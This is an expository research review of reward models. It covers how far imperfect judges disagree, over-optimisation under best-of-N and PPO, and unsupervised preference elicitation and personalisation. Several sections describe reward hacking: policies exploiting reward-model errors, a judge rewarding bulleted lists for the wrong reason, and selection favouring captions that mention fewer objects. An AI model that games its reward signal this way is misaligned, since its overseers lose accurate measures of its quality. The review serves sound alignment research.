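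The most that two reward models can disagree is the sum of their error rates, as long as both are right at least half the time. Two models that score 95% can disagree on at most 10% of items, while two that score 60% can disagree on up to 80%. Two weak reward models with the same score can therefore have very different preferences.

### Two probes from one set of edits

Li and colleagues deliberately trained two such models on their edited captions. They used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its caption before and after the edit. One probe learned from the quarter of edits that lowered the match most, and the other from a quarter that hardly changed it. Each trained on 15,000 pairs and took its input from the same frozen 2B network.

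The two probes scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that the researchers use to compare heads. On VL-RewardBench's false descriptions, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, but the order was reversed on its reasoning questions, at 63.4% and 56.8%. The gap on false descriptions is nearly three standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. The gap on reasoning is 1.7 standard errors because there are only 317 such pairs, so chance could explain it. In a repeat with the 4B network and 5,000 pairs per probe, the gap was 1.6 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 4.4 points on false descriptions, where the probe trained on edits visible to CLIP did better.

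The difference between the two sets of edits is less clear than the label "visible to CLIP" suggests. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit comes after the 77th token, and Li and colleagues took the "invisible" quarter from those pairs. The probes may therefore differ because of where the edits were rather than what they changed. Either way, the same program wrote all the edits, and the first benchmark showed almost no sign that the probes had learned different things.

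The mathematics of a linear probe explains how this can happen. The probe's score is w · h, where h is the network's averaged state for a response. Each training comparison supplies a difference, d = h(chosen) − h(rejected). The loss pushes w in the direction of d, more strongly the more probability the probe still gives to the wrong order, and a penalty on large weights pulls w back towards zero. The two forces balance where

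w = (β/λ) × average of [σ(−β w · d) × d]

Here λ is the penalty strength and β is the constant from the loss. The reward's direction is thus a weighted average of the differences within the training pairs, with the most weight on the pairs that the probe fits worst.

Suppose one feature tracks whether the colours in a caption are right and another tracks whether the numbers are right. A colour edit gives d = (1, 0) and a number edit gives d = (0, 1). With β = 1 and λ = 0.1, training on 90% colour edits and 10% number edits gives w = (1.56, 0.40). Reversing the proportions gives w = (0.40, 1.56). Both probes score every original caption higher than its edited copy, so both get 100% on a benchmark of single errors. But they rank two captions in opposite orders if one has the right colours and wrong numbers and the other has the right numbers and wrong colours.

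The optimiser that Li and colleagues used doesn't converge exactly to this equation's solution, so the equation explains the split but doesn't predict its size. Their other experiments suggest that the choice of pairs matters more than the details of training. They tried 540 combinations of learning rate, β and weight penalty, and selecting among them changed the benchmark score by 0.03 points.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

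A benchmark usually gives a reward model two responses to compare, often from different language models. In best-of-N, the reward model has to rank many responses from the same language model, and the best few may differ only slightly. Li and colleagues tested best-of-N with 16 responses per prompt. The table shows the percentage of 500 hard questions about photographs for which each method chose a correct answer.

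| Method of choosing | Answers from a 2B model | Answers from an 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one most-probable answer | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote among the 16 | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Likelihood under the untrained 2B network | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B probe trained on edited captions | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B probe trained on edited captions | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selection | 94.0 | 88.4 |

On VL-RewardBench, the 8B probe scores 68.2%, the 2B probe 66.9% and the untrained likelihood judge 56.9%. But the likelihood judge chose better answers from the 8B model than the 8B probe did, and it trailed the 2B probe by a margin within the sampling error. Which of the two probes did better also depended on which model had written the answers. On two other question sets, MathVista and MMMU, majority vote beat the probe by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the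 candidate answers, especially on whether the language model's most common answer is usually right, and that benchmark rank does not predict the gain in either direction.

The results for captions were worse. CHAIR, an automatic check, flags a caption that mentions an object absent from the picture. Averaged over four tests, it flagged 37% of the language models' captions without selection and 40% when the 8B probe selected them. A perfect selector would have reached 8%. The probes had learned their training task, since they ranked a real caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they could not identify the most accurate of 16 real captions.

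Li and colleagues then replaced the planted errors with the language model's own. They sampled its answers and captions, used automatic checks to sort them into successes and failures, and trained the same kind of probe on 3,462 pairs. The captions it selected had a CHAIR rate 5.1 points lower than captions without selection (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). On captions excluded from its training, the reduction was 4.1 points. It was the only one of the three probes that improved the captions, but it scored lowest on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5% compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the two trained on edited captions.

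The improvement is narrow because CHAIR both supplied the training labels for captions and measured the result, and it checks only for a fixed list of objects. A probe could score well by choosing captions that mention fewer things. The probe also closed only 17% of the gap to perfect selection. A similar experiment on generated images used a different checker, which tested whether each picture contained the requested objects, colours and positions. An 8B probe trained on checked outputs beat random selection by 5.4 points, while a 2B probe trained on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random.

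The gain also did not clearly carry over to training the language model. One round of training reduced the CHAIR rate from 44.6% to 41.4% with pairs ordered by the automatic checks, and to 41.2% with randomly ordered pairs.

### Images optimised for a metric

The same problem appears in image processing. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, took eleven metrics that score how close an image is to an original. They used each metric to train four networks, one each for removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images and compressing them. Twenty-five people then compared the outputs of the 44 networks in pairs, with at least five judgements for each of 4,400 pairs.

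MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales, predicts the human ratings in standard collections far better than the average absolute difference between pixels does. But training with MS-SSIM gave no significant improvement over training with that simple difference on any of the four tasks. LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to human choices about damaged photographs, has a correlation of only 0.67 with human ratings on the colour images of TID2013, the second lowest among the ten metrics for which Ding and colleagues list a figure. Yet LPIPS and DISTS, both built on VGG's features, gave the best results on every task except removing noise. VSI has the highest correlation, 0.90, but the network trained with it to remove blur produced severe ringing (false ripples around edges).

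Each metric had its own faults, some of which came from its formula. GMSD compares the local edges in two images and takes the standard deviation of the differences. If the distortion is large but the same everywhere, the standard deviation is zero, which is a perfect score. The usual test collections contain few such images, but a network trained on the metric can produce them because its training objective doesn't penalize them.

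### Past the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration of this problem for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled. They then optimised replies for the smaller models and scored those replies with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. This decline is called over-optimisation.

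For best-of-N, the large model's score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(a − b d), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here n is the number of samples, d measures how far selection has moved the replies from what the language model would normally write, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a score of 1.25. Taking the best of 60,000 would lower the score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

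In this experiment, the large model supplied every training label and also judged the outcome, so the labels contained no errors by the standard of the test. Over-optimisation still happened because the smaller models had learned the large model's preferences imperfectly. More comparisons and bigger reward models delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of more preference data, so developers cannot use their results to calculate how many extra labels they would need for a given amount of protection against over-optimisation.

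Random error alone can't explain a fall in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out how this relates to accuracy. If the model orders a share A of pairs correctly, the share of any gain in its score that is real comes to

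sin²(π(A − ½))

This is 65% at 80% accuracy and 71% at 82%. Under these assumptions, reward models with equal accuracy are equally good to optimise, and more optimisation never makes replies worse. Gao and colleagues saw replies get worse, so their reward models must have had errors of another kind, such as consistently overrating some type of reply that the language model could learn to write.

### Accuracy as a forecast

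Wen, Lou and colleagues tested the forecast with ten reward models. They trained all ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true judge, with the other nine as imperfect copies. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. Some reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. With one judge, quality hardly dropped under heavy selection, while with another it declined for nearly every copy.

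They also found that which test pairs are most informative depends on how the developer will use the reward model. For best-of-N, these pairs compare a middling reply with a poor one. For PPO, which pushes further towards high scores, they compare a very good reply with a middling one. A measure of how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy was nearly useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

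*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that write out a judgement before choosing a reply. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. The researchers then used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

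Lai and colleagues suspect that RRM-32B often chose the right reply for a bad reason. In their example, someone's presentation has gone terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A language model trained by that judge could learn to write lists. They used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B's reason did not fit the reference for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. This is suggestive, but a model's written reasons may not have determined its choice, and the two judges differ in many other ways.

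Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that training with a more accurate judge sometimes produced lower-rated language models. They trained some judges of creative writing to write out their reasoning before the verdict and others to answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating. Those ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and a smaller follow-up with a different evaluator model was inconclusive, so the result may not hold for human readers.

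*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that scores on its benchmark correlate highly with results in both best-of-N and PPO. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), three ways of training reward models ranked in the same order on pairwise accuracy and on choosing the best of four replies. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the rankings from three benchmarks with later performance and found Spearman correlations of at most 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The highest values of weighted τ, another measure of rank agreement, were 0.34 and 0.48.

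Part of the conflict probably comes from the range of models in each comparison. Accuracy can separate a good reward model from a poor one without separating two good ones. The amount of optimisation also matters. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally in best-of-N selection among four replies, but two of them quickly led to worse replies under PPO, which applies much more optimisation over thousands of training steps.

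*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by its likely harm to training, since some errors do no harm. This weighted measure usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict that performance better than its average result does.

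### Models trained on the same labels

The available evidence suggests that training reward models on human labels does not ensure that they reward the same things. Raychev and colleagues trained all their judges on labels by one evaluator, but the two training methods produced judges that rewarded different things. Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma reward models still had different values after training on identical preference data. In image processing, Ding and colleagues began with a simpler test. A program starts from noise or a damaged picture and adjusts it until the metric rates it as close as possible to the original. Two metrics learned from human ratings, PieAPP and Deep-IQA, did poorly, while LPIPS, also fitted to human choices, passed. Ding and colleagues attribute the failures to the information that the networks discard.

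None of this shows whether human-trained models differ from one another as much as they differ from models trained on a proxy. For materials, one could train the human-labelled network several times with different random seeds and count how often the copies disagree. If two copies disagreed on 15% of triplets, and a human-trained and a BRDF-trained network disagreed on 17%, the source of the labels would explain little of the disagreement between the two kinds of network. If the copies disagreed on only 5%, the labels would explain most of it. Delanoy and colleagues report one network of each kind, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

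The experiments with verified errors suggest that human labels could also help because people can judge whatever a language model currently writes, including new kinds of reply that its training has produced. The automatic checks did this for absent objects and wrong answers, but Li and colleagues did not train a probe on human choices between the same captions, so it is unknown whether people would have done better. Fresh labels may not always be necessary. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a reward fixed before training did not overrate the language model's answers, on average, at any point in 100 training steps, even though other models had written the answers used to calibrate it. This could be checked because the questions had answer keys.

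Where there is no answer key, human labels have a weakness that an objective proxy signal may not share. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that human approval is both the training signal and the test, so failures in the two will be correlated. If annotators tend to trust confident replies, a reward model trained on their choices will favour confidence, and other annotators with the same habit will approve of the result. Those annotators would mark down a model trained on correctness checks for preferring a hesitant but accurate reply. The pairs on which two such models disagree could therefore reveal the annotators' mistakes as well as the models'.

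## Preferences that features and proxies cannot supply

People disagree about which replies are better, so two reward models can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose one company's customers like short answers and another's like long ones. Both companies ask a developer for a reward model and supply the same prompts and replies, with no record of anyone's choices and no description of what their customers like. If the developer uses the same method for both, they get the same reward model, apart from random variation in training, and it can suit only one of them.

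If the two groups of customers make opposite choices on every pair, the reward model's average agreement with them is 50% whatever the method. If the groups make the same choice on a share s of the pairs, the highest possible average is

s + (1 − s) / 2

which is 80% when s is 0.6. Better features cannot raise this limit, and neither can a proxy signal computed from the same replies.

Some information about each group's taste must therefore come from outside the unlabelled data. One reliable choice between a short and a long reply would be enough, as would the instruction "keep it short". The argument does not show that real groups often differ this much. If s is close to 1, a method can do well by finding the taste that nearly everyone shares, which pretraining text may well reveal.

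Human labels don't solve the problem if the developer pools both groups' choices and trains one reward model on them, because both companies again get the same reward. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of most reward models in use.

### Poems about the sun

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) trains a model on labels that the model can predict from one another. Wen and colleagues, who developed the method, built a test it was bound to fail. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned "sun". That poem always counted as the better one. They asked Llama 3.1 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

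The network must have registered the word "sun", but nothing led it to sort poems by that word. Adding "I like poems about the sun" to the instructions, or providing a few labelled pairs, would presumably have led it to do so.

A score at chance level is easy to recognise if one has some test judgements. A method can also learn the wrong concept and produce confident scores, which is harder to notice.

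### When something else stands out more

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how often this happens. They used tasks about truth, which have answer keys, but one could use the same methods to find preferences. Some of the methods prompt a pretrained Llama model, including one related to ICM that needs less compute and feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples over several rounds. Others, such as CCS, train linear probes without labels. Another probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also work on harder questions.

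Canavan and colleagues first tested the methods with a distracting feature. Each problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, came with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably more salient to the model than either of these.

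Telling the model what to look for did not reliably help. LIAR is a collection of political statements, each labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many probes found by principal component analysis. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

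Unbalanced training data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues collected sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded a ROC-AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The effect of imbalance was hard to predict. On mathematics, CCS got much worse when every training solution was correct, but did as well as or better than before when every solution was wrong.

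The last test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that bearing arms should be a fundamental right. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and opinions in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the scores for mathematics and politics. If mathematical claims score +1 or −1 equally often and every opinion scores 0, the result is 100%. If the opinions also score +1 or −1, it is 50%. No method without labels for this task reached 60%, although some separated correct from incorrect solutions well. They were about as confident about politics as about arithmetic. A reward model built this way could take a side on a question that divides its users without anyone having chosen that side.

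Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a probe on the CCS objective and the labelled number comparisons together, and they separately combined up to 256 probes by weighted vote. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. They did not test methods that fine-tune the whole network, and some of their datasets are artificial. However, they gave the unsupervised probes some help by using the answer key to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

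They also warn that a developer may not notice such failures, because labels that track political leaning instead of the requested factual correctness will still be consistent and confident.

### Moral judgements that most people share

ICM has done much better on everyday morality. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to four pretrained models. On 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, matching or beating fine-tuning on human labels.

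On ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, ICM's gains depended on the type of question. On commonsense cases, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% and Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. On the utilitarian questions, it raised Llama from 52% to 60% and Mistral from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the model only has to pick the more pleasant of two experiences, such as a younger brother giggling during a game or the game tiring him out for a nap. ICM did worst on these questions, which look more like ordinary preference comparisons than any others in the benchmark.

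ETHICS excluded ambiguous cases, in some parts requiring four out of five annotators to agree, and recruited annotators from only three English-speaking countries. Success on the remaining cases is good evidence that pretraining supplies widely shared judgements, but little evidence about questions that divide people.

A third benchmark combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, making 8,094 claims, and counts how often a model denies a group a right. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of the claims, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. The right answer is the same for every group, so the labels for one group predict the labels for all the others. ICM searches for this pattern, and would be less useful where groups want different things.

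Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model. ICM labelled 4,000 examples, a first reward model learned from them, and that model labelled the rest of a set of about 199,000 examples to train the final one. The final model agreed with 71% to 75% of held-out moral judgements, which they describe as close to the result with human labels. A language model trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model. They mention no human judges for this comparison, so it is weak evidence of which language model people would prefer.

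### The values that come with the base model

A developer who collects no preference labels still gets a reward with some set of values. As described earlier, Llama and Gemma reward models keep different values after training on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues also measured the difference between the two language models directly, by treating it as a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives to it, then log q − log p is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. To keep words that neither model would use from dominating the results, they multiplied this by the average of the two probabilities:

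score = ½ (p + q)(log q − log p)

A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.3 in Llama scores 0.22. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love".

"Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size. This is evidence against the hope that larger pretrained models will converge on one set of values that everyone can use. Reward models based on Llama also ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to positive questions, while those based on Gemma ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

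Large amounts of preference data do not always remove the difference. Two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 preferences still showed a striking gap. That group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

Most of these tests use one-word answers, so the effect on longer replies may be smaller. Christian and colleagues did not ask which model's values are closer to those of any particular group of people. Still, if the two companies skipped human labels, their customers would get the values of whichever base model the developer picked.

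### How many labels it takes to pick a direction

If a network already represents what a group cares about, labels only have to identify the right direction among the candidates. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, so even a person who never made a mistake would have to label at least ten pairs.

Real labels contain errors. If a label is wrong 20% of the time, it conveys at most

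1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.278 bits

and 10 / 0.278 is about 36 labels. The number rises steeply with the error rate, from 19 labels at 10% to 84 at 30% and 344 at 40%. It rises slowly with the number of candidates, because doubling the list adds only one bit. A list of a million would take about 72 labels at an error rate of 20%.

This is an ideal minimum, which assumes that every comparison divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. A simpler procedure is to label random pairs and keep the candidate that matches the most labels. If any two candidates disagree on a random half of the pairs, the chance of keeping a wrong one after n labels is at most

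1,023 × 0.9ⁿ

which falls below 5% at 95 labels. Dozens of labels can therefore be enough, where Kirin's probe used 32,000. But the probe had to fit 2,048 free weights, while this calculation starts from a finished list of candidates.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies nearly the same idea, treating earlier users as the candidates and giving each one a weight. When a new user chooses between two screens, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the earlier users who would have made that choice. Suppose there are four earlier users with equal weights, two of whom would choose the left screen, and answers are 80% reliable. If the new user chooses the left screen, the weights of those two rise from 0.25 to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.1. The uncertainty drops from 2 bits to 1.72, a gain of 0.278 bits, as in the formula above. The new user is then shown the pair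 of screens with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

### What a few labels achieve

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared rewards:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y)

Many users' choices determine the shared rewards φ, so a new user's choices only have to determine the J weights λ. The new user labels the pairs for which the method's prediction is most uncertain. With 15 pairs chosen this way, the method performed as well as with more than 40 random pairs.

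One of their datasets has 84 simulated users, each with a different combination of two traits, such as a liking for concise replies. Identifying one of these users takes 6.4 bits, which requires at least 7 labels if all are correct and 23 if a fifth are wrong. Personalised replies beat the original model's replies 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Most of the benefit thus came within about the number of answers needed to identify a user from perfect labels. Five answers cannot identify every user but still helped, presumably because knowing one of a user's two traits already improves the replies.

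Personalisation also helped real people. After making 15 choices each, 28 volunteers preferred personalised replies to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also represents each user by a combination of learned features, and its method adapts to a new person with a few dozen ranked pairs. That is close to the 36 in the example, although the method does not choose from a fixed list of directions.

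Accuracy can also level off much earlier. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 59.8% accuracy on a personalised version of Chatbot Arena with one preference pair per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Three binary choices can separate users into at most eight groups, so the model is probably sorting people into broad types. Capturing finer differences would take more labels per user, or a model that makes better use of the fourth pair.

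All these methods need few labels from a new user because they have already learned from many others. Shenfeld and colleagues collected 100 preferences for each of their 84 simulated users, or 8,400 in all, and used data of this kind to learn the shared rewards. The ideal minimum doesn't count any labels used to find the candidates. In principle, unsupervised features could supply the candidates without any preference labels. They did so for gloss, where a few automatic labels might also have been enough to choose a direction.

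Unlabelled replies can supplement a person's preference labels. Xu and colleagues first train a reward model on each user's labelled comparisons. They then use it to label other replies for that user, keep only the high-confidence labels, and train a new model on both sets. The same reply can therefore count as good for one user and bad for another, but only because the two users made different choices in their original comparisons.

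The table shows percentage agreement with held-out choices. LoRe, the personalised model without unlabelled replies, has the same kind of scoring head as Xu and colleagues' model.

| Test | Pooled reward model | Personalised, labels only | Personalised, with unlabelled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 100 labelled examples per user | 63.2 | 65.3 | 70.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 25 labels per user | 80.3 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
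| Chatbot Arena, new users with 12 labels each | 78.1 | 78.4 | 81.0 |

On Chatbot Arena, a pooled model was right about 80% of the time, so most choices there seem to follow tastes that people share. Adding personal labels and unlabelled replies together raised accuracy by about three points. Scores varied by two or three points between repeated runs, so the exact size of this gain is uncertain. The gain was larger for the Reddit summaries, but raising the number of labelled examples per user from 100 to 150 added only 0.2 points.

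### A description instead of labels

A sentence can easily convey ten bits. "Prefer poems that mention the sun" picks out one preference from a vast number, without anyone having to compare poems. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to the values of different personas. It relies on a person's position on one issue limiting their likely positions on others, so the search can fill in the rest without labels. By the argument about the two companies, the method still needs information about which persona it is modelling.

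Users' descriptions of what they want did less well than labels in the one direct comparison here. PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,500 people around the world, includes instructions that participants wrote for their own ideal assistant. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave a language model these instructions, its replies beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. With their own method, the win rate was 76.7% with five answers from the user and 80.2% with ten.

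Those answers, however, came from language models imitating the participants, because too few people in the original data had judged the same replies. A language model also judged which reply won. Simulated users probably choose more consistently than real ones, which would make labels look better than they are. The comparison should be repeated with people.

Descriptions are still likely to fall short, because a person may not know what they like until they see two versions, and the model may not apply the description as they meant it. For example, it labelled political leaning when a prompt asked for factual correctness. Someone who asks for "concise" replies may want 100 words instead of 200, but not 20. The developer could find the limit by asking them to choose between a 100-word reply and a 20-word one.
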